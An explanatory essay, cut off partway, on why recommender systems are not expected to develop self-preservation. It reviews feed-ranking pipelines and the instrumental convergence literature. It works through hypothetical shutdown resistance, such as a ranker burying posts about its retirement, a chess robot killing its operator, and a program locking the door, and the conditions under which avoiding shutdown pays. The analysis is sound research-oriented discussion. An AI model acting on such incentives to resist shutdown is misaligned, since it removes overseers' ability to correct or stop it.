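# Why recommendation systems are not expected to develop self-preservation, and when a narrow optimiser becomes a concern

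## How a recommendation system works and what self-preservation would mean for it

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that picks items such as videos, posts, products or songs for a person from a large stock and ranks them. Video services and online shops use recommenders on their home pages, and social networks use them in their feeds. Nobody can scroll through the whole stock, so the ranking largely determines what each person sees. Companies train recommenders on records of users' past behaviour and judge the results by measures such as clicks, time spent and purchases. The recommender is therefore a standard example of a narrow optimiser, which is a system built or trained to score well on one measure, with a fixed kind of input and a fixed kind of output.

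Few researchers expect a video feed to resist being shut down, though writers on AI risk often expect this of a capable system, because a system that no longer runs cannot pursue its goal. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruism, lists self-preservation among the goals that advanced AI systems would tend to share, whatever else they pursued. The explanation for why a video feed is different starts with what a recommender does in the half-second after somebody opens an app.

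### What happens when somebody opens a feed

LinkedIn runs a feed for 1.2 billion members. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, its engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the model that now orders most of that feed. Other large platforms follow much the same steps.

The system first collects candidates. A big platform may hold billions of items and has a few hundred milliseconds to answer, so it cannot examine each one closely. Usually, a method that needs little computation cuts the stock to about a thousand items, and a model that needs much more computation examines only those. *MUSE* (2025) describes this approach for adverts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The numbers vary widely. LinkedIn's ranker typically scores 512 posts per request. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* gives a figure of about 1,000 videos, and its *Instagram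 Reels Chaining AI system* about 100. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, cuts in several rounds. Logs from early 2024, which *UniRec* (2026) uses as test data, show 8,000 candidates reduced to 3,000, then 500, 100, 10 and finally 6.

The method that needs little computation is often a search for similarity. X (2026), formerly Twitter, explains its version in the notes to its published code. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and fetches the posts with the largest totals. Posts from accounts the user follows skip this search and come from a store of recent posts.

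Next, the more computationally demanding model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. LinkedIn's model reads up to 1,000 of the posts the member saw most recently, along with the member's response to each, and estimates the probability of several actions. According to its engineers, the two most important are a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time, which differs by type of post) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share). X's model estimates 15 probabilities per post, including those of the user marking the post as uninteresting, muting or blocking its author, or reporting it. Instagram's system also estimates how likely a viewer is to leave a video within three seconds. *DRanker* (2026) describes the ranking model for the Disney+ homepage, which predicts only whether a user will engage with a title and for how long.

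A formula then turns the predictions for each item into one number, and the system sorts the items by that number. The system also applies some simple rules before or after sorting. X removes posts the user has already seen and lowers the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly. LinkedIn applies what its engineers call "business logic" to the sorted list.

Finally, the system logs what it showed and what the user did, and the model trains on this log. Each showing of a post to a user is one example, and the user's actions are what the model should have predicted. LinkedIn keeps only a random tenth of the showings that drew no click, because there are so many, and updates its ranking models daily with the new data. Disney+ also prepares new data daily and retrains its model several times a week. The system can learn only from reactions to what it has shown, because there is no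 data on whether anyone would have liked a video that nobody saw.

### A ranking by hand

Suppose the system has narrowed the candidates to three videos: a bread-baking tutorial, a clip of two celebrities quarrelling, and a friend's holiday film. The model predicts four things about each, and the platform has chosen a weight for each prediction. This example uses invented weights of 1 for a click, 0.5 for each minute of expected watch time, 2 for a like, and −20 for a "hide", where the user asks to see no more videos like it.

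| Video | Chance of a click | Expected minutes watched | Chance of a like | Chance of a hide | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread tutorial | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.76 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.48 |
| Friend's holiday | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.68 |

For the tutorial, the sum is 0.10 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.002 × 20 = 0.76. The tutorial ranks first, the holiday film second and the quarrel last, even though the user is most likely to click the quarrel. Two users in a hundred would hide the quarrel, which lowers its score by 0.40.

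If someone at the company changes the weight on a hide from −20 to −2 and leaves everything else alone, the quarrel's score rises to 0.84. It takes first place, ahead of the tutorial at about 0.80 and the holiday film at about 0.70, although the model's predictions about the user have not changed.

X's real formula has this additive form, and Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction within it in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* They treat the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each response is worth. In X's 2023 code, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes. In the weights X published in August 2026, the figure for a reply was down to 5.0. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms adjust their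 weights frequently.

An additive formula also lets one kind of response make up for a lack of another, so a post that will draw hardly any replies can still score well if it draws enough likes. Li and Gao argue that this helps posts linking to unreliable websites. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of replies, reposts and quotes combined for posts with unreliable links, against 46.4% for posts with reliable ones. They rebuilt the 2023 system as a simulation and added a rule that marks down any post with few predicted replies and quotes. At the stricter settings, the unreliable sources' share of what users saw fell by about 8%. This is a modest effect in a simulation, and the rule did not hold back individual misleading claims. Still, it is a concrete example of a score that rewards something its designers may not have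 meant to reward.

### The terms that the argument needs

Whether a system could come to protect itself depends partly on how it learns and what the learning rewards. An **objective** is the quantity that a training process or a choice rule pushes up or down. A recommender has several, and they are easy to confuse. Training reduces the model's prediction errors. Sorting puts the item with the highest weighted score at the top. The company wants to increase time spent or revenue, and keeps or discards whole versions of the system on that basis.

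A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a feed, the situation is the user, the moment and the available items, and the action is the ordered list. The policy includes everything used to produce that list from the situation, so the weights and filters are part of it as well as the model.

**Supervised learning** means learning from examples that come with the right answer. LinkedIn trains its ranker this way, with a standard penalty for error. If the model gave an action the probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p* when the user took that action and −ln(1 − *p*) when the user did not. The model gave the holiday film a 0.15 chance of a like, so the penalty is 1.90 if the user likes it and 0.16 if not. Over many such cases, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of users who actually like the film, here 15 in 100. Making the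 films more likeable would not lower the penalty further.

A **contextual bandit** (named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine) learns from its own choices. In each round, it receives data about the situation, picks an action and gets a reward for that action only. Because it gets no data on the alternatives, it has to try uncertain options now and then, such as putting the holiday film first for a few users. The method assumes that its choices don't affect the situations it will face later.

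**Reinforcement learning**, in its full form, drops that assumption. An action can change the situation that follows, and training gives the action credit for rewards that arrive later. If the rewards at successive steps are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the system learns to raise the sum

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

Here γ is the **discount factor**, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of its value a reward keeps with each step into the future. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about 35% of its full value, and at γ = 0.99, about 90%. At γ = 0, only the present step counts, and such training is usually called myopic. The **horizon** is how far ahead results count at all. For a feed, a short horizon might end with the next click, while a long one might include whether the user returns next month. Some companies have tried reinforcement learning in their recommenders, but the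 LinkedIn ranker learns to predict responses to posts, one post at a time.

An **agent** is a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and receives their results as it goes. For example, a program that plans a trip by searching for flights, comparing them and booking one is an agent. A **language model** is a model trained on a huge body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Large language models are general-purpose systems because they have broad knowledge of the world and can do many kinds of task. Some platforms have begun to build them into their recommenders.

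### What it would mean for a feed to preserve itself

People use "self-preservation" loosely, for at least three different things. In the strict sense, a system preserves itself when it represents its own shutdown, replacement or alteration as a possible event, and acts to make that event less likely because staying in operation serves its goal. For example, if LinkedIn's engineers planned to retire their ranker, a self-preserving ranker might bury posts about the plan in those engineers' own feeds, or fill the feeds with whatever kept them from finishing the job. Burying the posts would not prove self-preservation, since the ranker may only be predicting that engineers will find them dull. The ordering would have to depend on whether it could affect the shutdown. If burying the posts could no longer delay the retirement, a self-preserving ranker would stop burying them, while one that was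 only predicting boredom would continue.

A system can also stay in use simply because it performs well. LinkedIn compared its new ranker with the old one in live tests on members. Hertel and colleagues report that time spent rose by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, and the new ranker took over most of the traffic. The ranker's behaviour led to its adoption and now helps keep it in use, but this doesn't require the ranker to have any information about the tests or the existence of a rival.

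Owners also protect their recommendation systems. A company whose feed brings in its advertising revenue will pay for backup servers, engineers on call and, if necessary, lawyers. It may also keep the system's workings private. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X released in 2025 and found 13 places where the running system depends on something missing from the release. All 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0 in the public code, and the real values were kept elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer attribute such gaps partly to trade secrets and partly to the fear that full disclosure would help people game the system. X later published weights, which suggests that the company can change its mind about this. A regulator who tried to have such a feed switched off could meet strong resistance, all of which would come from people rather than from the system.

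The debate about AI and shutdown concerns self-preservation in the strict sense. A recommender can stay in use because it performs well and its owners fight to keep it, even if nothing inside the system represents shutdown. So we can infer very little about whether a feed is protecting itself from how hard it is to remove.

Recommenders are powerful systems that order what billions of people see, and their targets do not match what people want from them. The companies themselves describe the target as an approximation. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), for example, explains that the company combines many predictions, some from behaviour and some from surveys, to get "as close as possible to the right content". Why, then, do researchers not expect such a system to act against its own shutdown? And what would a company have to change in how it builds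 or trains a recommender before researchers should expect that?

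## What a system needs before staying switched on serves its goal

The argument for expecting self-preservation from a machine starts from an ordinary goal, such as playing chess, and does not assume a fear of death or an instinct for survival. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) presents the part about the off switch simply enough for Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

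*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, describes a chess robot whose builder reassures nervous onlookers that someone can always unplug it. Once unplugged, the robot plays no more games, so that future scores very low by the robot's measure. If the robot picks whatever action has the highest expected score, preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist is likely to keep trying, killing the roboticist becomes a subgoal too, because the chess score includes no penalty for murder.

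Bostrom (2012) generalised the example in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom's **instrumental convergence thesis** holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses would let us predict something about a very capable system without knowing its final goal. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses them as grounds for fearing that such a system would cause a catastrophe by default.

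Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge an agent has to struggle against. Most people file a tax return, which helps with almost any plan that goes better without legal trouble, but nobody has a drive to file one.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts it as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Fetching coffee is a small goal that is soon completed, so it gives the robot a reason to stay on only until the coffee arrives.

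### Five conditions

The robots in these stories have more than a goal. The chess robot also has information about the plug, some way to interfere with the roboticist, and enough reasoning ability to connect the two with its future games. Spelled out, the argument needs five things:

1. The system's objective depends on future steps.
2. Whether the system survives makes a difference to that objective.
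3. The system represents shutdown as something that could happen.
4. It has an available action that changes the chance of shutdown.
5. It has enough planning ability, or the right training experience, to find that action.

An ordinary recommender lacks several of these, but each of them can also be missing from a much more impressive system.

Bostrom's argument begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can do more to achieve its goal if it is still around later. If the goal concerns only the present moment, being around later does not help achieve it.

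It is easy to overlook that a system's survival has to serve its goal, because it does in all the famous examples. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states this as an assumption. In its example, a system that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself, provided that it predicts fewer paperclips if it stops working. If the factory plans to replace it with a faster machine, the same goal favours the replacement. Bostrom makes a related point about software, which can make exact copies of itself. If a thousand copies of a program are running, the survival of any one copy may hardly matter for its goal. It matters more that some system with the same goal keeps running.

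Chess also shows why a system needs to represent shutdown. An ordinary chess program looks many moves ahead and plays better than any human, but it only considers arrangements of pieces on a board, so it never compares a future in which it is on with one in which it is off. A crude representation would be enough, as long as something inside the system varied with the chance of shutdown and affected what the system does.

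Even a program that only produces text or rankings can affect its own future if people read the output and act on it. The action does not have to look like resistance, since a ranker that buried posts about its own retirement would be using only its normal output.

A system can learn or work out in two ways which actions make its shutdown less likely. It can plan, using a model of the world to predict the result of each option. Or training can teach it such an action directly, if shutdowns occurred during training, some actions made them less likely, and those actions earned more reward as a result. A system that never encountered a shutdown in training cannot have learned to avoid one by trial and error, so it would have to infer the danger from more general knowledge.

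### When preventing a shutdown pays

A small calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a system earns a reward *r* at every step, and someone will shut it down with probability *q* at the end of the current step. The system can prevent this by giving up reward *c* now.

If it survives, it earns *r* at the next step, the one after that, and so on. Discounted back to the present, those rewards add up to γ*r* + γ²*r* + γ³*r* + …, which equals γ*r*/(1 − γ). Without the payment, the system loses this whole sum with probability *q*. Prevention therefore pays if

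*q* · γ*r*/(1 − γ) > *c*

Take a reward of 1 per step, a 1% chance of shutdown and a cost of 0.5, which is half of one step's reward.

| Discount factor γ | Value now of all later rewards | Gain from removing a 1% risk | Worth a cost of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The answer changes at a γ of about 0.98. The system's reward per step, the risk and what it gives up to stay on are the same in every row, and only the weight on future reward differs.

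The numbers depend on generous simplifications. The danger comes only once, and prevention always works. The reward stays constant until shutdown, then stops completely, and is in the same units as the cost. The system also has the correct value of *q* and makes no errors in the calculation.

Some of these can change whether avoiding shutdown is worthwhile. If the 1% risk returned at every step and a single sacrifice of reward removed it permanently, the gain would be *r*/(1 − γ) − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *q*)), which is about 49.7 at γ = 0.99 and 0.83 at γ = 0.9. The sacrifice would then be worthwhile in both cases. Suppose instead that the risk comes only once, but the owners would install a replacement that earns 0.6 per step, and the objective counts the replacement's rewards. Only 0.4 per step is then at stake, so the gain at γ = 0.99 falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and the sacrifice is no longer worthwhile.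 If the replacement earned more than 1 per step, shutdown would give a better result under the system's own objective.

The result in the bottom row stays the same under all of these changes. At any γ above zero, a system that loses something by shutdown would gain from preventing it if it had to give up little enough to do so. At γ = 0, the system would gain nothing from preventing shutdown, however little it had to give up. An easier way of preventing shutdown could therefore change what a short-sighted system should do, but not what a myopic one should do.

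### The path through "still running"

The AI researcher Tom Everitt and his colleagues study incentives with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. They say that a system has an **instrumental control incentive** on a variable when its decision can change its expected reward through its effect on that variable. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

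In the shutdown example, the system decides whether to pay. One arrow runs from "pay or not" to "reward now", because paying lowers the present reward. Another runs from "pay or not" to "still running at the next step", and a third runs from there to "rewards at later steps". The incentive to control whether the system is still running comes from this longer path.

Breaking either arrow in the longer path removes the incentive to stay switched on. If no available action affects the shutdown, the arrow into "still running" disappears. If the discount factor γ is zero, later rewards are not part of the objective, so staying on adds nothing to it. Staying on also adds nothing if a replacement would earn exactly the same reward.

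The diagram shows which variables matter to the objective, but it does not cover every condition on the list. An outside observer can draw it even for a system that has no information about its own shutdown. An incentive in this sense is a fact about the situation, and the system may never act on it.

A system can have an incentive to stay switched on and still be right not to act on it. At γ = 0.9 in the table, the system would score 0.09 higher if it were certain to be running at the next step and everything else stayed the same. But it would have to give up 0.5 to gain that 0.09, so acting on the incentive would be a mistake.

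### How many goals favour staying on

The calculation above deals with one goal, but the convergence thesis is about a wide range of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove a version of the thesis using a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. The model has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each state that might follow an action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, meaning that no action leads out of it.

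A small invented example shows how the proof works. A robot at a doorway can enter Off, where it stays forever, or step into a hallway. From the hallway it must continue to Room A or Room B, where it also stays forever. Off, the hallway and the two rooms each have a different reward. If the robot's objective is its average reward over an endless future, its one moment in the hallway makes no difference, so the optimal policy is to go to whichever of Off, Room A and Room B has the highest reward.

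The same four numbers can be assigned to the four places in any order. Off beats both rooms in one-third of the orders, and the optimal policy avoids Off in the other two-thirds. If the hallway leads to ten rooms, the optimal policy avoids Off in ten out of eleven orders. This is because the robot can end up in many more places if it stays on, not because Off is unattractive in itself.

In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to this reshuffling. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to states, and compare how many reassignments favour each course of action. They show that when one set of final destinations contains a relabelled copy of another set, plus additional destinations, more reassignments favour the larger set than the smaller one. They did not survey the goals that engineers write down, and they acknowledge that some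 reassignments may be far more likely in practice than others.

The result applies to any single place where a robot could stay forever, so it also implies that the robot will tend not to sit permanently in one particular spot on the floor. But the robot can cross that spot and move on, whereas it cannot leave shutdown once it has entered. For most reward functions, the optimal policy therefore has to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

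The shutdown result depends on the horizon. It applies to average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. At γ = 0, an optimal policy goes to the next state with the higher reward. The robot at the doorway would compare only Off and the hallway, and Off would have the higher reward in half of the orders, however many rooms lay beyond. Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal for all values of γ, but only in environments with symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy. They conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at others' expense when γ is close to 1.

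The other big limit is that the theorems are about optimal policies. An optimal policy is the best of all possible rules, whether or not any training process could find it. For example, an optimal policy for choosing a lottery ticket picks the winning one. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which two of the destinations can each be reached by only one particular action, and the number of available actions is about ten billion digits long. When one of those destinations offers the best reward, an optimal policy takes the right action immediately, but a system that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find it. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that real tasks usually hide part of the situation from the system, and that their theorems do not prove that a future superintelligent system would seek power.

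Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, narrows this gap somewhat by extending the results to "retargetable" decision-making procedures. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing a setting can point it at many different outcomes. Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, since developers want to train the same kind of system for many tasks. The extension makes the tendency less dependent on perfect optimisation, but it still concerns what happens across a range of settings, and developers choose a particular setting for a reason.

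### When a useful means is not worth pursuing

In his statement of the thesis, Bostrom argues that certain means would help with many goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims, calling the one about usefulness Goal Realization and the one about behaviour Goal Pursuit. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals will not necessarily sacrifice the rest for something that helps with one.

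In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes the same distinction and emphasises what it takes to acquire something useful. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. He also describes an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving her own mind first would only delay the delivery. The shutdown calculation at γ = 0.9 has the same structure, because survival is useful there but securing it loses more than it gains.

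Gallow rejects the objection that any action would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that Sia's downsides are small is making an assumption about her desires, which were supposed to be unknown. This answer is only partly convincing, because how long an action takes and how likely it is to succeed depend on ability as well as desire. A more capable system could probably disable an off switch faster and more reliably, whatever it valued. Still, Gallow is right that the argument has to include the downsides of preventing shutdown, and the popular versions with chess and coffee leave them out.

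Gallow then tests the claim about behaviour by drawing Sia's desires at random from all possible desires and working out which choices they would make rational. He finds that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more options later, but he finds no general bias towards survival. He concludes that if we know nothing about Sia's desires, we should not think it more likely than not that she will choose what promotes her survival.

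This seems to contradict Turner and colleagues, who also start from ignorance about the goal. The results probably differ partly because the models describe what comes after shutdown differently. Turner and colleagues usually treat it as a single state with a single reward. Gallow assigns a value to every complete way the world could go, and it could go many ways after a machine is off. Some of Sia's possible desires would concern those differences.

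Thorstad challenges the counting more directly with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that a system can never leave. Inside, the system moves between states, doing something like counting sheep. If Dreamland had a hundred states and the rest of the world had two rooms, the highest number would fall inside Dreamland in 100 orders out of 102. The same counting would then predict that most systems would choose to stay in Dreamland forever. If that prediction were right, there would be an easy way to keep a dangerous system harmless. One could object that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and an off switch, but that means giving up the idea that the number of states tells us what an agent will prefer.

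This is a serious problem for using the theorem as a forecast. The mathematics is correct, but the prediction depends on how finely the modeller divides the world, which the theorem does not specify.

Tarsney's case for survival rests on the range of results an agent could bring about from each position, not on a count of states. A result here is a set of probabilities for how things turn out. An agent that no longer exists can do nothing, so it is left with one result. If it survives, it can still get that result by doing nothing, and it can usually get others as well. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose a position that adds to its options in this way than one that does not. It might also give something up or take some risk to get there.

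Dreamland does not undermine this argument, because the number of states on either side does not matter. The argument does require that running and doing nothing leads to the same future as being off, which Tarsney acknowledges is an idealisation. This assumption can easily fail when people are involved. A company that switches a system off may hire staff or install something better, but it might do neither while the old system sits idle. If the better system would achieve the old system's goal more fully, shutdown would serve that goal better than staying on.

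Tarsney and Gallow agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that random goals favour having more choices later. Tarsney treats survival as a typical case of this, whereas Gallow says only that survival and having more choices may overlap in particular decisions.

Tarsney also shows that when options involve trade-offs, we can't always rank them by power in a way that predicts an agent's choice without knowing its goal. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one option might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first option, which lets it rule that outcome out. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of about 11%.

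He concludes that the convergence thesis is true but may often predict little. It would predict more for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. It may predict relatively little in a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power takes resources and is risky.

Much of Thorstad's paper disputes a bigger claim than self-preservation, that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He correctly points out that avoiding shutdown does not amount to this, since a system could hide a backup copy of itself and do nothing further to gain power. That part of his critique therefore does not affect the argument about off switches.

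Thorstad's last objection does affect this argument. Suppose an agent's values favour shutdown, but most reshufflings of those values would favour staying on. Thorstad asks why that should tell us anything about the actual agent, which acts on the values it has. It would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the reshuffled values. He gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he did not get his values at random from his upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would not make him much more likely to commit any of these crimes.

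Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They write that we should expect a reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions "in the absence of prior information", and that designers do have such information because they try to specify good rewards. The remaining disagreement is about how well training works. Thorstad is optimistic about language models. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real tools and a real shutdown approaching. Researchers have since tested that more directly.

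Thorstad's optimism also depends on the system having a broad understanding of what people want, which a narrow optimiser lacks. He accepts that a simple hard-coded target can be badly wrong, and gives maximising video watch time as one example. So if a video feed does not resist shutdown, it cannot be because the feed has good values.

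## Why an ordinary recommender does not meet these conditions

LinkedIn's ranker is a typical recommender. Engineers train it on logged responses, it scores the candidate items for each request, and a newer version soon replaces it. It does not meet the two conditions that concern its objective. The other three are less clear-cut, and a feed with a billion readers arguably meets one of them.

### Checking the ranker against the list

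The first condition is an objective that depends on future steps. In supervised training, the penalty for a prediction depends on a response the user has already given, so nothing the user does later can change the penalty.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, model supervised learning and contextual bandits as problems with a single decision. A single decision can still have effects over time. In one of their examples, posts influence a user's opinions, which in turn influence what the user clicks. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that an incentive to control opinions requires both that the content changes the opinions and that the changed opinions affect the system's score.

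Suppose a user clicks on 20% of political posts and 25% of baking posts, but seeing one political post would raise the click rate for politics to 60% from the next day. If the recommender shows one post a day for two days, choosing politics both times gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 expected clicks, while choosing baking gets 0.5. If the score uses only the user's original tastes, politics scores 0.4 and baking still scores 0.5, so the recommender no longer scores higher by changing the user's tastes. *Incentives for Responsiveness* proposes this kind of scoring to remove the incentive.

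The separation is less clean in practice. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that it depends on where the model of the user came from. If developers fitted the model to past clicks, as they commonly do, then a change in how people react to recommendations will also change the predicted clicks. This applies to a recommender that engineers retrain every day, because today's feed affects tomorrow's log. But training on that log tomorrow does not reward today's model for having influenced it.

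A company can also make a supervised system's rankings depend on longer-term outcomes. It can train the system to predict, for example, whether a user will come back within a month, and give that prediction a weight in the ranking formula. The system would then favour posts that tend to bring people back, which would partly meet the first condition.

An ordinary recommender does not meet the second condition, that the system's own survival makes a difference to the objective. A user's return counts the same whichever version of the ranker is running by then. Even a ranker that aimed to maximise future clicks would usually have no reason to avoid being replaced. The next version has learned from fresher data and will probably predict better, so replacement would bring more clicks.

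The third condition, representing shutdown, is harder to rule out completely. LinkedIn's model takes as input the posts a member has seen and the member's responses to them, not the engineers' plans. Still, a burst of posts about the ranker's retirement would change some of the numbers inside the model, so some of these might vary with the chance of shutdown. The model would use them only to predict who will respond to which post.

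Of the conditions, the ranker comes closest to meeting the fourth, an available action that changes the chance of shutdown. Its only output is an ordered list, but that list could influence the engineers, journalists and politicians who read it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) attributes to an agent an instrumental goal of causing an event only if the agent can cause the event and doing so increases its expected reward. A ranker might be able to delay its retirement by ranking certain posts low, but the delay would not improve its score.

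The remaining condition is the ability to find such an action. The ranking process does not compare one series of feeds with another, so the ranker has no multi-step plan in which staying in use could be a step. Training does not provide this ability either, because the training data has an entry for each showing of a post but none for a version being replaced because of what it had shown. Engineers do compare whole versions and keep the better one, but they do this outside the training run.

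A ranker can still have a large effect on people even if nothing in its training rewarded that effect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a way of removing the incentive to change users' preferences in a simulated recommender. Preferences changed less, but they still changed. They drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happens whenever a recommender is accurate.

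The table compares the ranker with two other kinds of system. The last column describes a language-model agent with tools, such as a program that writes and runs code for an engineer.

| Condition | Supervised recommender | Chess or Go program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective depends on future steps | No, unless engineers add a slow outcome | Yes, up to the end of the game | Often, if developers trained it on long tasks |
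| Survival makes a difference to the objective | No | Not in the game as the program models it | Yes, if shutdown would leave the task unfinished |
| Represents shutdown | Barely | No | Yes, it can read and write about shutdown |
| Has an action that affects shutdown | Perhaps, through what people see | No, only moves on the board | Sometimes, if it can run commands or send messages |
| Can find that action | No | No, it plans only over board positions | Possibly, by general planning |

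The last column describes what such an agent could do in the right circumstances. Whether it does so is a question for experiments.

### Skill and scope in chess and Go

Game-playing programs show that a system can plan extremely well and still meet few of the conditions. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Today's best programs beat every human at both games in ordinary play.

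A typical game-playing program searches ahead from the current position through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It estimates how good the resulting positions are and uses the estimates to choose its next move. This is real planning towards a distant goal, since the program may give up a valuable piece to reach a winning position many moves later.

Suppose an operator reaches for the power cable when the chess program is one move from winning. This does not change the position on the board, so it does not change the program's calculation. Boudry's essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* uses this example against Russell's line about coffee. No chess engine resists being unplugged just before checkmate, even though an unplugged engine cannot deliver it.

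Boudry, a philosopher, explains this partly by calling the engine's goal "myopic". But the engine calculates far ahead within the game, so its goal isn't myopic in the machine-learning sense. Its model of the world is narrow and includes only the board.

A chess player who runs out of time loses, and tournament programs ration their thinking time because programmers gave them the clock as an input. A programmer could, in principle, also give the program the probability that the operator will cut the power, count a power cut as a loss, and include locking the door among the program's possible moves. The same search would then lock the door whenever doing so won more games. The program would be no better at planning than before, but its search would now cover the power cut and a way to prevent it.

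### Would more capability be enough?

Improving a recommender on its training target doesn't make its ranking depend on its own survival, because a better ranker under that target is only one that predicts responses more accurately. Even a perfect ranker would place a post about its own retirement according to how engineers were likely to respond, whether or not the post could affect the retirement.

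Greater accuracy might lead a model to meet some of the other conditions, though. To predict people's behaviour very well, it might need to learn a lot about the world, including how companies run their feeds. It would then represent shutdown better and perhaps have more of the knowledge needed to influence it. To develop self-preservation, it would still need an objective that surviving helped it achieve.

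We can infer only so much about a model's goals from its training target. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner now rejects the idea that a reward function specifies a system's goal, and describes reward as shaping the system's internal machinery during training. If he is right, a model trained on a short-sighted target could still have a longer-term goal. But training gives no reward for acting on such a goal, so anyone who expects one has to explain where it would come from.

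A critic of the idea that YouTube's recommender could become generally intelligent argued in 2021 that training on video titles and viewing statistics does not reward clever planning in the physical world until the model is already generally intelligent. A robot that has to cross a room benefits from planning slightly better, but a ranker's training does not reward it for slightly better plans for dealing with its engineers.

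### The argument that YouTube's algorithm could become general

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who makes science videos on YouTube, took recommenders much more seriously than this. In his conference talk *The fabulous endeavor* (Hoang, 2020), he counted YouTube's recommender among the most powerful AIs of the day. He also leads Tournesol, a project that collects experts' comparisons of YouTube videos to improve what the site recommends.

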